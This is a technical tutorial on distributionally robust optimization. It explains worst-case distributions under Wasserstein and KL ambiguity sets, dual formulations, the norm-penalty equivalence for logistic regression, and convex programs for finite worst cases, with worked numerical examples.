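# Generating Worst-Case Samples in Distributionally Robust Learning

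## What is a worst-case distribution?

Distributionally robust learning trains machine-learning models for data that may differ from the training data. The modeller specifies a set of probability distributions close to the observed one and looks for the parameters that minimize expected loss under the worst member of the set, called the worst-case distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces* (Zhu, Zhu and Xie, 2024) also uses its other common name, the least favorable distribution.

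The general method, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), comes from operations research. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied how much stock a seller should order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) name him as the pioneer of DRO in their survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place the method between two older ones. Stochastic optimization assumes the decision-maker knows the distribution exactly. Robust optimization assumes only a range of possible outcomes and guards against the worst one. DRO becomes stochastic optimization when its set of possible distributions has one member, and robust optimization when the set contains every distribution on the range.

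### Ordinary training and shifted data

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $\ell(\theta, v)$ for the loss of that model on a data point $v$. Ordinary training takes the data $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and looks for the $\theta$ that minimises the average loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i).$$

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. The average estimates the loss the model will have in use, and the estimate is good as long as the data in use come from the distribution that produced the training set.

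When they do not, the minimiser can be systematically wrong. The tutorial *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) shows how, using a seller like Scarf's. Each unsold unit costs the seller $h$, and each unit of unmet demand costs $b$. The best order is the $b/(b+h)$ quantile of demand. With $h=1$ and $b=3$, that is the quantity that demand stays below three times out of four. A seller who estimates this quantile from last year's sales will run short too often if demand rises and be left with unsold stock if it falls. More sales records from last year would not help, because they only make the estimate of last year's quantile more precise.

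The same problem arises in medical prediction. The experiments in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) use records of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions across the United States. They compare a hospital whose patients are close to the overall average with three others: one with younger patients and more African American patients, one with more white patients, and one with older patients. A model fitted to patients at one of these hospitals is applied to a different population when another hospital adopts it. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites a study on the same database in which several leading methods for handling distribution shift failed to improve predictions of in-hospital death across hospitals.

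### The min-max problem

The nominal distribution, $P$, is the one the modeller assumes the data come from. In practice $P$ is often the training set itself, with probability $1/n$ on each point. The ambiguity set is the set of distributions close to $P$, here all those within a distance $\delta$ of it. DRO solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{B}_\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[\ell(\theta,v)],\qquad \mathcal{B}_\delta=\{Q:\ W_2(P,Q)\le\delta\},$$

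where $W_2$ is a distance between distributions that the next few paragraphs define. For a fixed $\theta$, the search for the $Q$ with the highest expected loss is the inner maximisation, or "nature's subproblem" in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues. The highest expected loss, as a function of $\theta$, is the robust objective. The $Q$ that attains it is the worst-case distribution. (Sometimes no $Q$ does. On unbounded data the highest loss can be a limit that distributions approach without reaching, a case that *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats.)

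A worst case always belongs to a particular model. Change $\theta$, and a different $Q$ may become the worst.

Which distribution is the worst case depends on what "close" means. Early work on DRO fixed a few moments, such as the mean and variance, and admitted every distribution that matched them. But very different distributions can share the same moments, as Kuhn and colleagues note, so these sets always include implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. Later work mostly measures how far $Q$ is from $P$, and two measures matter most here.

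The Wasserstein-2 distance counts movement. Picture $P$ and $Q$ as two piles of sand. A transport plan $\pi$ says how much sand goes from each place $x$ in the pile $P$ to each place $v$ in the pile $Q$, and the cost of moving a unit of sand is the squared distance it travels. The distance is the square root of the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_2(P,Q)^2=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,v)\sim\pi}\,\|v-x\|^2 .$$

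The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities and ignores where the points lie. For distributions on a finite list of points, with probabilities $p_i$ under $P$ and $q_i$ under $Q$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is infinite if $Q$ gives positive probability to a point that has none under $P$. When $P$ is the training set, every $Q$ at a finite KL divergence therefore puts all its probability on the training points. If the true distribution is continuous, it lies outside every KL ball around the training set, however much data the modeller collects. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) makes this point in favour of Wasserstein balls, which contain both discrete and continuous distributions. Some other divergences allow new points, but in the analysis of *Distributionally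 Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), the support of the worst case can differ from that of the nominal distribution by at most one point. The restriction comes as much from the choice of $P$ as from the divergence, since a KL ball around a smooth $P$ contains other smooth distributions.

### A penalty in place of a fixed radius

Most methods for generating worst-case samples replace the hard limit $\delta$ with a charge for distance. In the form that Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, use, the problem is

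$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[\ell(\theta,v)]-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\,W_2(P,Q)^2 .$$

The penalty parameter $\gamma>0$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving points. A larger $\gamma$ weakens the penalty and so allows larger shifts. Notation varies in the literature. The 2026 tutorial uses $\lambda$ for $\gamma$, while in Zhu, Zhu and Xie $\lambda$ multiplies the distance and equals $1/\gamma$, so a larger $\lambda$ means smaller shifts.

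The expected loss and the transport cost are both averages over points, so the inner maximisation splits into a separate problem for each $x$. The nominal point $x$ moves to

$$T(x)=\arg\max_{v}\ \Big\{\ell(\theta,v)-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|v-x\|^2\Big\},$$

provided this maximiser exists and is unique. The function $T$ is a transport map, and $Q$ is the distribution of $T(x)$ when $x$ comes from $P$. (The same splitting underlies the dual form, which gives the value of the inner maximisation without any search over distributions.)

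### A worked example

In this example, the data points are $-1$, $0$ and $2$, each with probability one third. The model is a single number $\theta$, held at $0$, and its loss on a point $v$ is $(v-\theta)^2/2$. We set $\gamma=1/2$.

On the original data the losses are $0.5$, $0$ and $2$, which average $0.83$. With $\gamma=1/2$ the charge for moving a point from $x$ to $v$ is $(v-x)^2$, so each point moves to the $v$ that maximises

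$$\frac{v^2}{2}-(v-x)^2 .$$

The derivative, $v-2(v-x)$, is zero at $v=2x$. The second derivative is $-1$, so this is a maximum. Each point doubles, so the worst-case distribution puts probability one third on each of $-2$, $0$ and $4$. The losses there are $2$, $0$ and $8$, with an average of $3.33$.

The points moved by $1$, $0$ and $2$, so the mean squared distance is $(1+0+4)/3=5/3$. No other plan gives a smaller value, because on a line the mean squared distance is smallest when the points stay in order, as they do here. The Wasserstein-2 distance is $\sqrt{5/3}$, about $1.29$. The penalty is also $5/3$, which leaves a penalised value of $3.33-1.67=1.67$.

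The example also shows how the penalty and the radius correspond. Because $Q$ maximises the penalised objective, no distribution within $1.29$ of $P$ can have an average loss above $3.33$, since it would have a higher loss than $Q$ and no larger penalty. So $3.33$ is the robust objective at $\theta=0$ for an ambiguity set of radius $1.29$. Other values of $\gamma$ correspond to other radii. In general each point moves to $x/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.1$ the distance is only $0.14$ and the average loss is $1.03$, while at $\gamma=0.9$ the distance is $11.6$ and the average loss is $83.3$. When $\gamma\geq 1$, the loss grows at least as fast as the penalty for moving the points, so the points go to infinity and the inner maximisation has no solution.

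Now charge for KL divergence instead, with weight $\lambda=1$:

$$\max_{Q}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[\ell(\theta,v)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P).$$

Zhang and Wang (2026) state the solution in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* and credit it to Hu and Hong. The solution leaves every data point $x_i$ in place and gives it a probability proportional to $\exp(\ell(\theta,x_i)/\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the exponentials for the losses $0.5$, $0$ and $2$ are $1.65$, $1$ and $7.39$. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about $0.16$, $0.10$ and $0.74$, and an average loss of $1.55$.

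| Distribution | Points | Probabilities | Average loss | $W_2$ from $P$ | KL from $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | −1, 0, 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case, Wasserstein penalty ($\gamma=1/2$) | −2, 0, 4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3.33 | 1.29 | infinite |
| Worst case, KL penalty ($\lambda=1$) | −1, 0, 2 | 0.16, 0.10, 0.74 | 1.55 | 1.43 | 0.35 |

The gap between $3.33$ and $1.55$ means little in itself, because there is no reason to treat $\gamma=1/2$ and $\lambda=1$ as equally severe. It matters more that reweighting cannot raise the average loss above $2$, the largest loss in the data, however weak the KL penalty, because it can at most put all the probability on the point $2$. Moving points has no such limit. The distance columns also show that the reweighted distribution is farther from the nominal one in $W_2$ than the doubled distribution is, although its average loss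 is less than half as large. The distance is large because reweighting moves probability to the point $2$ all the way from $-1$ and $0$.

### Value, weights and samples

In the literature, "solving the inner maximisation" can mean producing any one of three outputs, and much of what follows depends on distinguishing them.

One product is the worst-case value, a single number such as $3.33$. A modeller who can compute this value for every $\theta$ can minimise it to obtain a robust model without learning which distribution was the worst. The value may be enough for choosing parameters, but it does not show what a damaging input looks like.

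A worst-case distribution can also be the existing data with new weights, which is what the KL penalty produces. These weights are easy to use. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) applies them in training by drawing hard examples more often. The weights also show where in the data a model is weak, because high-loss examples get more probability. But reweighting cannot add events that are missing from the data. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025), a paper on keeping mobile networks running through disruptions, has this limitation because training can emphasize rare events only if they are in the training set.

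The remaining product, which the Wasserstein penalty leads to, is new samples, points such as $-2$ and $4$ that appear nowhere in the data. Here the formula $T(x)=2x$ produces them. It also applies to data that nobody has collected yet, so a new observation of $1.5$ goes to $3$. The 2026 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues gives another case with a formula, in which the nominal distribution is a standard Gaussian in the plane and the loss is a point's first coordinate. Every point shifts by $\gamma$ along that coordinate, so the worst case is the same Gaussian, moved sideways. With the quadratic loss of the running example, points far from $\theta$ instead move farther than points near it. For a neural network, $T$ has no formula and must be computed or learned.

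Solving a robust problem can produce a worst-case distribution $Q$ without changing the model at all. The running example held $\theta$ at $0$ to keep the arithmetic short, but ordinary training would choose the mean of the data, $1/3$. The Wasserstein-penalised problem with $\gamma=1/2$ gives the same $\theta$, because each point contributes $(x-\theta)^2$ to the objective after the penalty. This is exactly twice its ordinary loss, and doubling an objective does not change where its minimum lies. The KL penalty does change the model, raising the best $\theta$ to about $0.47$, close to the midpoint between the two extreme data points.

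### What the samples are for

The oldest use is stress testing, which began in finance, where regulators ask what would happen if the economy suffered a particular shock. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) traces a systematic version to Breuer and Csiszár, who looked for the distribution that maximises a portfolio's loss within a limit on KL divergence. Cheng et al. (2025) extend the case to self-driving vehicles, power systems and healthcare, where the outcomes that matter most are rare and damaging, and historical records hold few of them. A grid operator could learn from a worst-case value how bad things could get, but needs samples to have scenarios to examine, run through other software, and reject if they make no physical sense. These scenarios are also specific to the system under test. *Assured autonomy*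 (2025) distinguishes failures that damage the policy in operation from extremes in general. For example, a record-breaking storm is a poor test of a grid that handles storms well but fails in mild weather with an unusual pattern of demand.

Samples can also show which features a model depends on. Monteiro and Loubes built a test bench for this that needs only the model's outputs. It shifts the data by the smallest Wasserstein-2 distance that brings one feature's average to a chosen value, then records how the predictions change. They tested it on models that predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, using census data on 48,842 people. Raising the average age increased the share of people classed as high earners, up to an age of about 50. More years of education also increased it, and capital gains had the largest effect on one of the four models, a naive Bayes classifier. These shifted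 samples are not strictly worst-case, because the tester chooses the direction of the shift without using the loss. As Monteiro and Loubes acknowledge, the shifted records also have no true labels, so the test bench can measure how predictions change but not whether they get worse.

Training is the use closest to the min-max problem. The modeller moves the data to their worst-case positions, updates $\theta$ to reduce the loss there, and repeats. The 2026 tutorial does this for an investment portfolio of six funds that hold shares, bonds and gold, using daily returns from 2023 and 2024 for training and later returns, through 2025, for testing. A generative model fitted to the training returns supplies the nominal scenarios, which are then pushed towards losses with $\gamma$ set to $0.01$, $0.1$, $1$ or $10$. Larger values allow harsher scenarios, but the portfolio trained at $\gamma=0.1$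 did best, both on the actual test returns and in a simple stress test that lowered every fund's daily return by $0.001$, a tenth of a percentage point. The exercise is meant as an illustration, and a test with six funds and one period is only weak evidence about robust investing.

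## How can the robust objective be solved without constructing the worst case?

A modeller needs only the worst-case value to find a robust $\theta$, and a training algorithm often needs only the gradient of that value. Both can be computed without searching over distributions.

### The Wasserstein dual

For a fixed $\theta$, the dual form of the inner maximisation is

$$\max_{Q:\,W_2(P,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}[\ell(\theta,v)]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\delta^2+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\max_{v}\big\{\ell(\theta,v)-\lambda\|v-x\|^2\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

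The left side is a search over every distribution within $\delta$ of $P$. The right side is a search over a single number $\lambda$, with a separate search for the best $v$ at each data point. The number $\lambda$ is a price per unit of squared distance, equal to $1/(2\gamma)$ in the penalised problem. (Where no maximum exists, "max" here means the limiting value.)

To derive it, first turn the limit on distance into a price. Any $Q$ in the ball has $\delta^2-W_2(P,Q)^2\ge 0$, so adding $\lambda$ times this quantity to the expected loss cannot lower it. Dropping the limit afterwards can only enlarge the maximum. Hence, for every $\lambda\ge0$,

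$$\max_{Q:\,W_2(P,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\lambda\delta^2+\max_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\lambda W_2(P,Q)^2\big\}.$$

$W_2(P,Q)^2$ is the smallest average squared distance over all transport plans from $P$ to $Q$. Subtracting this minimum is the same as choosing the plan that makes the difference largest, so $Q$ and the plan can be chosen together. The second term becomes the maximum of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell(\theta,v)-\lambda\|v-x\|^2]$ over all plans $\pi$ whose starting points follow $P$.

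This is the penalised problem again, so it splits by data point, and the best plan sends each $x$ to a $v$ that maximises $\ell(\theta,v)-\lambda\|v-x\|^2$. The right side of the dual is therefore an upper bound for every $\lambda$, and minimising over $\lambda$ gives the tightest one.

*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) shows that the bound is exact by treating the worst-case value as a function $V(\rho)$ of the budget $\rho=\delta^2$. This function is concave because an equal mixture of two distributions has the average of their expected losses and needs at most the average of their budgets. A concave curve lies below all its tangent lines, and at each $\rho$ the lowest of those lines touches it. The tangent with slope $\lambda$ has intercept $\max_\rho\{V(\rho)-\lambda\rho\}$, which is the penalised value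 from the first step. Minimising the tangent's height at $\rho$ over $\lambda$ therefore recovers $V(\rho)$ exactly.

This argument needs few assumptions. The loss can be non-convex and even discontinuous, and $P$ can be any distribution under which the expected loss is not minus infinity, as long as the point-by-point maximisation in the last step is valid. The 2015 proof in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* had assumed a finite training set and a piecewise concave loss. The formula can fail when the radius is exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loss that is $0$ at the origin and $1$ everywhere else, with all of $P$ at the origin. At any positive radius, all the probability mass can move off the origin, so the worst-case value is $1$. At radius zero the true value is $0$, but the formula still gives $1$.

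### The dual on the running example

The data are $-1$, $0$ and $2$, with $\theta=0$ and loss $v^2/2$. For each $x$ the inner search maximises $v^2/2-\lambda(v-x)^2$. When $\lambda>1/2$ the maximiser is $v=2\lambda x/(2\lambda-1)$ and the maximum is $\lambda x^2/(2\lambda-1)$. The mean of $x^2$ is $5/3$, so with $\delta^2=5/3$ the dual asks for the smallest value of

$$\frac53\left(\lambda+\frac{\lambda}{2\lambda-1}\right).$$

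The derivative of the bracket is $1-1/(2\lambda-1)^2$, which is zero at $\lambda=1$. The bound there is $10/3$, the same $3.33$ that the doubled points $-2$, $0$ and $4$ gave earlier. Other values of $\lambda$ give higher bounds, such as $3.75$ at $\lambda=0.75$ and $4.44$ at $\lambda=2$, but each is still a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses this property to certify trained models, because any fixed $\lambda$ gives a guarantee, though possibly a loose one.

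When $\lambda\le 1/2$, the same case as $\gamma\ge 1$ earlier, the loss outgrows the cost of moving and the inner maximum is infinite. This threshold is the loss's growth rate, which measures how fast the loss increases relative to squared distance far from the data. In the general form used in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, the search for $\lambda$ can ignore values below the growth rate, and an infinite growth rate makes the worst-case value infinite at any positive radius.

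For this loss one can carry out the minimisation over $\lambda$ by hand for every $\theta$ and every $\delta$. Writing $M(\theta)$ for the mean of $(x_i-\theta)^2$, the robust objective is

$$\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{M(\theta)}+\delta\big)^2 .$$

It contains no worst-case distribution. $\theta$ enters it only through $M(\theta)$, which confirms that the best $\theta$ is the mean of the data, $1/3$, for any radius.

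### The KL dual

The KL dual follows from the exponential weights given earlier, $q_i=p_i\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)/Z$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss at point $i$ and $Z=\mathbb{E}_P[\exp(\ell/\lambda)]$. Then $\log(q_i/p_i)=\ell_i/\lambda-\log Z$, so the penalty $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ equals $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\lambda\log Z$. Subtracting it from the expected loss leaves $\lambda\log Z$. For a hard limit $\eta$ on the divergence, Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that

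$$\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\le\eta}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\eta+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

In the running example with $\lambda=1$, the exponentials of the losses average $3.35$, and the logarithm of that average is $1.21$. Adding the divergence of $0.35$ gives $1.55$, as before. The value reaches its maximum of $2$ once $\eta$ is $\log 3$, about $1.10$.

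At a fixed $\lambda$, the logarithm in this objective does not affect which $\theta$ is best, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent can minimise the average of $\exp(\ell/\lambda)$ instead. Zhang and Wang propose this method for the penalised problem. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, the problem is jointly convex in $\theta$ and $\lambda$.

This approach requires a condition on the tails of the loss. Hu and Hong show that the worst-case value is finite only if $\mathbb{E}_P[\exp(\ell/\lambda)]$ is finite for some $\lambda$. When losses are heavy-tailed, as they often are in finance, the value is infinite however small the radius. A training set always meets this condition because it has finitely many losses, so the computed value can be finite even when the value for the underlying distribution is infinite.

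The KL formula also gives the worst-case distribution $Q$, because the terms inside the average are the weights. If $P$ has a density, so does $Q$. In the running example, if $P$ is a standard normal distribution and $\lambda=2$, multiplying its density by $\exp(v^2/4)$ and normalizing gives a normal distribution with variance $2$, which is easy to sample. *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of $\mathcal{H}_2$ Synthesis* (2026) gives a multidimensional version for control systems. When the disturbances are zero-mean Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, the KL worst case is also a zero-mean Gaussian, with a different covariance.

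### When robustness is a norm penalty

Sometimes the Wasserstein dual collapses into a form that practitioners were already using. Logistic regression predicts a label $y\in\{-1,+1\}$ from features $x$ with the log-loss $\log(1+\exp(-y\langle\theta,x\rangle))$. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, use the Wasserstein-1 distance, which charges for distance and not its square. If labels cannot change, their robust objective is

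$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle}\big)+\delta\,\|\theta\|_* .$$

This is ordinary training plus a norm penalty whose coefficient is the radius of the ball. The dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$ is the largest change in $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ that a unit move of $x$ can produce. If distance is Euclidean, the dual norm is also Euclidean. If distance is the largest change in any single feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $\theta$, and penalizing it tends to set many of them to zero.

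The formula follows from the dual, which subtracts $\lambda$ from the loss for each unit a point moves. Moving $x$ by one unit changes the log-loss by at most $\|\theta\|_*$, and far on the wrong side of the decision boundary the loss rises at almost exactly that rate. If $\lambda<\|\theta\|_*$, the inner maximum is infinite because moving a point farther in that direction increases the objective without bound. If $\lambda\ge\|\theta\|_*$, no move increases the objective, so every point stays put and contributes its original loss. The dual is therefore minimized at $\lambda=\|\theta\|_*$, where the term $\lambda\delta$ becomes the penalty $\delta\|\theta\|_*$.

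The equivalence depends on the linear model, the log-loss, the Wasserstein-1 distance, features free to take any value, and labels that cannot change. The last condition is the hardest to defend because, as Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out, it assumes that the features determine the label exactly and that labels are recorded without error. They recommend a finite cost $\kappa$ for changing a label. Flipping the label of a correctly classified point raises its log-loss by $y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle$, so the objective gains the average of $\max\{0,\,y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle-\lambda\kappa\}$ over the data, with $\lambda$ now chosen jointly with $\theta$. The problem remains convex but is no longer plain penalised regression. In their largest test, with 1,000 data points, a general-purpose solver took 9.2 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds for ordinary logistic regression. *A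 First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2019) later developed a specialised algorithm for the problem.

Other combinations of loss and ambiguity set have similar reductions. For example, Kuhn and colleagues derive a penalty on the variance of the loss in their survey, for a linear loss and a KL ball around a Gaussian. But as Sinha and colleagues note, the Wasserstein problem can be converted exactly to penalised training only for a limited class of convex losses and transport costs, so the inner maximisation is still needed for a neural network.

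### The gradient without the distribution

Training by gradient descent needs the slope of the robust objective in $\theta$. That looks awkward, because the worst-case points move whenever $\theta$ does. The envelope theorem, also known as Danskin's theorem, removes the difficulty. If $T(x)$ is the unique maximiser for $x$, then under suitable smoothness conditions

$$\nabla_\theta\,\max_v\big\{\ell(\theta,v)-\lambda\|v-x\|^2\big\}=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,v)\Big|_{v=T(x)} .$$

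To compute the gradient, one finds the worst-case point $T(x)$, holds it fixed, and differentiates the ordinary loss there with respect to the model parameters. $T(x)$ moves as the parameters change, but this has no first-order effect because the slope in $v$ is zero at a maximum.

In the running example with $\lambda=1$, the loss $(v-\theta)^2/2$ has slope $\theta-v$ in $\theta$. At $\theta=0$ the worst-case points $-2$, $0$ and $4$ give slopes of $2$, $0$ and $-4$, which average $-2/3$. The penalised objective for this loss is the mean of $(x_i-\theta)^2$, whose slope at zero is also $-2/3$. Raising $\theta$ to $0.1$ lowers the true objective from $1.667$ to $1.610$. Keeping the worst-case points at their old positions gives $1.605$ instead, so freezing them introduces an error of only $0.005$ for this small step.

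Sinha and colleagues state the conditions for this in robust training. The gradient of the loss must change by at most some $L$ per unit of distance that the data point moves, and the penalty $\lambda$ must be large enough to make the inner problem strongly concave, so that it has a single peak. This requires $2\lambda>L$, or equivalently $\gamma<1/L$. In the running example $L=1$, so the condition is again $\lambda>1/2$. The condition rules out large shifts for most networks. For networks built from ReLU units, which are not smooth, they prove that finding the maximiser is NP-hard.

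Their training procedure draws a training point, moves it approximately to its worst-case position, takes one gradient step in $\theta$ and goes on to the next point. In their implementation, this took five to ten times as long as ordinary training. The procedure does construct worst-case points, but only for training data and the current $\theta$, and it does not use them again after the step.

### What the shortcuts leave out

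| Shortcut | What it returns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein dual | Worst-case value and the best price $\lambda$ | The worst-case points, unless one stores the maximisers |
| KL dual | Worst-case value and a weight for each data point | Any point outside the support of $P$ |
| Norm penalty | Robust objective as a formula in $\theta$ | All information about the worst case |
| Envelope theorem | Gradient of the robust objective in $\theta$ | Worst-case positions for data outside the training set |

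In *Flow-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2024) object more strongly to the Wasserstein dual. They argue that the least favorable distribution (LFD) "cannot be identified using the formulation", so one cannot sample from it. This is part of their motivation for FlowDRO, a method that trains a neural network to move data to their worst-case positions.

That is true of the minimum value alone, since many distributions have an average loss of $3.33$, but it is too strong for the dual as a whole. Computing the value normally requires finding the best $v$ for each $x$, and in the running example those maximisers are $-2$, $0$ and $4$, which are the worst case. The same paper, by Xu and colleagues, shows more generally that for a discrete $P$ the problem splits into one search per data point. It also shows that for a smooth loss with $\gamma<1/L$ each $x$ has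 a unique maximiser, and that the optimal transport map, when it exists, sends $x$ there. So in the penalised problem, unique maximisers always give the worst-case distribution.

If the radius is fixed and a data point has several equally good maximisers, one must still decide how to divide its probability among them to use up the budget. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* proves that, for a training set, splitting one point in two is enough whenever a worst case exists.

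A worst-case distribution may not exist, as in robust logistic regression with fixed labels. At the optimal multiplier, $\lambda=\|\theta\|_*$, every training point is its own unique maximiser, so the maximisers reproduce the training set. Yet the robust objective is higher than the training loss by $\delta\|\theta\|_*$. For example, with a single feature, $\theta=1$, and one data point at $x=0$ with label $+1$, the training loss is $0.693$, and with $\delta=0.5$ the robust objective is $1.193$. Moving the whole point by $0.5$ in the direction that increases the loss gives only $0.974$. Moving a tenth of its probability by $5$ gives $1.124$, and moving a hundredth by $50$ gives $1.186$. The loss approaches $1.193$ as an ever smaller share of the probability moves ever further, but no distribution attains it, so there is no worst-case distribution to sample even though the robust objective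 is known exactly.

FlowDRO's practical objection still applies. The maximisers found in training only give positions for the training points, so a new observation needs a new search. When $P$ is continuous, even the average in the dual generally has to be estimated from a finite sample, with a separate maximisation for each point drawn.

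## What does the exact worst case look like when data are finite?

When the nominal distribution is a training set of $n$ points, the worst case can be a short list of points with probabilities. Earlier methods looked for this list by solving a non-convex problem and could stop at a list that was not the worst. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn replaced that problem with a convex one in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, partly to supply distributions for stress tests.

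### A convex program for the worst case

Their program uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, as robust logistic regression does. It assumes that the loss is the largest of $K$ concave functions $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K$. The absolute error $|v-\theta|$ has this form, with the two pieces $v-\theta$ and $\theta-v$. The squared error in the running example does not have this form, and it grows so fast that its worst-case value is infinite under a Wasserstein-1 limit.

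In the notation used here, the program is

$$\max_{\alpha,\,u}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{ik}\,\ell_k\!\Big(x_i+\frac{u_{ik}}{\alpha_{ik}}\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i,k}\|u_{ik}\|\le\delta,\quad \sum_{k}\alpha_{ik}=1,\quad \alpha_{ik}\ge 0,$$

and every destination $x_i+u_{ik}/\alpha_{ik}$ must be a possible data value. The variable $\alpha_{ik}$ is the share of $x_i$'s probability that goes to a destination for piece $k$. The variable $u_{ik}$ is that share multiplied by the displacement, so dividing by the share recovers how far the probability moves. Its length $\|u_{ik}\|$ is the share times the distance, which is exactly what the budget $\delta$ limits. A solution gives the worst-case distribution directly, with probability $\alpha_{ik}/n$ on each destination.

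Each $x_i$ needs only one destination per piece. If its probability went to several points under the same piece, sending it all to their weighted average instead would not lower the expected loss, because the piece is concave, and would not raise the transport cost. Treating the product $u_{ik}$ as a single unknown makes the problem convex, because separate unknowns for the share and the destination would be multiplied together in the transport cost.

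Suppose the earlier data points $-1$, $0$ and $2$ are readings from a device that fails at $3$ or above and at $-3$ or below. The loss is $1$ for a failure and $0$ otherwise. This loss has three concave pieces. The first equals $1$ at $3$ and above, the second equals $1$ at $-3$ and below, and both are minus infinity elsewhere. The third is $0$ everywhere. With $\delta=2/3$, the solution is as follows.

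| Data point | Share $\alpha$ | Share × displacement $u$ | Destination | Probability under $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| −1 | 1/2 | −1 | −3 | 1/6 |
| −1 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 | 1/6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

No training point is a failure, but the worst-case failure probability is one half. The point $2$ is closest to failing, so it moves first. The point $-1$ moves next, but the budget allows only half of its probability to move.

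This worst case has four points, one more than the data, because one point splits. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, by Gao and Kleywegt, shows that one split is enough, so if a worst case exists, there is one with at most $n+1$ points. At the optimal dual variable $\lambda$, a data point may have several equally good destinations, but we need to consider only the nearest and the farthest. Choosing the share of each data point that goes to the farther one is a linear program with $n$ shares between $0$ and $1$ and a single budget constraint. It has a solution in which at most one share is strictly between $0$ and $1$, so at most one data point splits. In the device example, the optimal $\lambda$ is $1/2$. Moving the point $-1$ to failure raises the loss by $1$, but the penalty for moving it two units is also $1$, so moving it gains nothing.

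### When no worst case exists

Robust logistic regression with fixed labels has no worst-case distribution, because moving a smaller share of the probability further always raises the expected loss. In an example from Gao and Kleywegt, a small change in the loss can determine whether a worst-case distribution exists. The example has one data point at $0$, nonnegative data values, and the loss $\max(0,v-a)$, and its ambiguity set is a Wasserstein-1 ball of radius $\delta$.

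If $a\le0$, moving the whole point to $\delta$ gives the worst possible loss, $\delta-a$. If $a>0$, the loss stays at zero until $v$ passes $a$, so small moves don't increase it. Moving a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability to $\delta/\varepsilon$ works better. It uses the budget exactly and gives an expected loss of $\delta-a\varepsilon$, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough that $\delta/\varepsilon>a$. This loss approaches $\delta$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but no distribution reaches $\delta$, because the loss is strictly smaller than $v$ at every positive $v$ and the average distance moved is at most $\delta$.

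With $a=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, a distribution that puts probability $0.001$ at $500$ comes within $0.001$ of the limit. It would be a poor source of samples, because on average only one draw in a thousand would differ from the original data point.

In the convex program, this escape appears as a share $\alpha_{ik}$ that tends to zero while $u_{ik}$ stays fixed. In their survey, Kuhn and colleagues give a more general program whose solution can have a zero share and a nonzero displacement term. They prove that this term points in a direction in which the space of possible data is unbounded, and they use it to construct distributions that approach the worst-case value.

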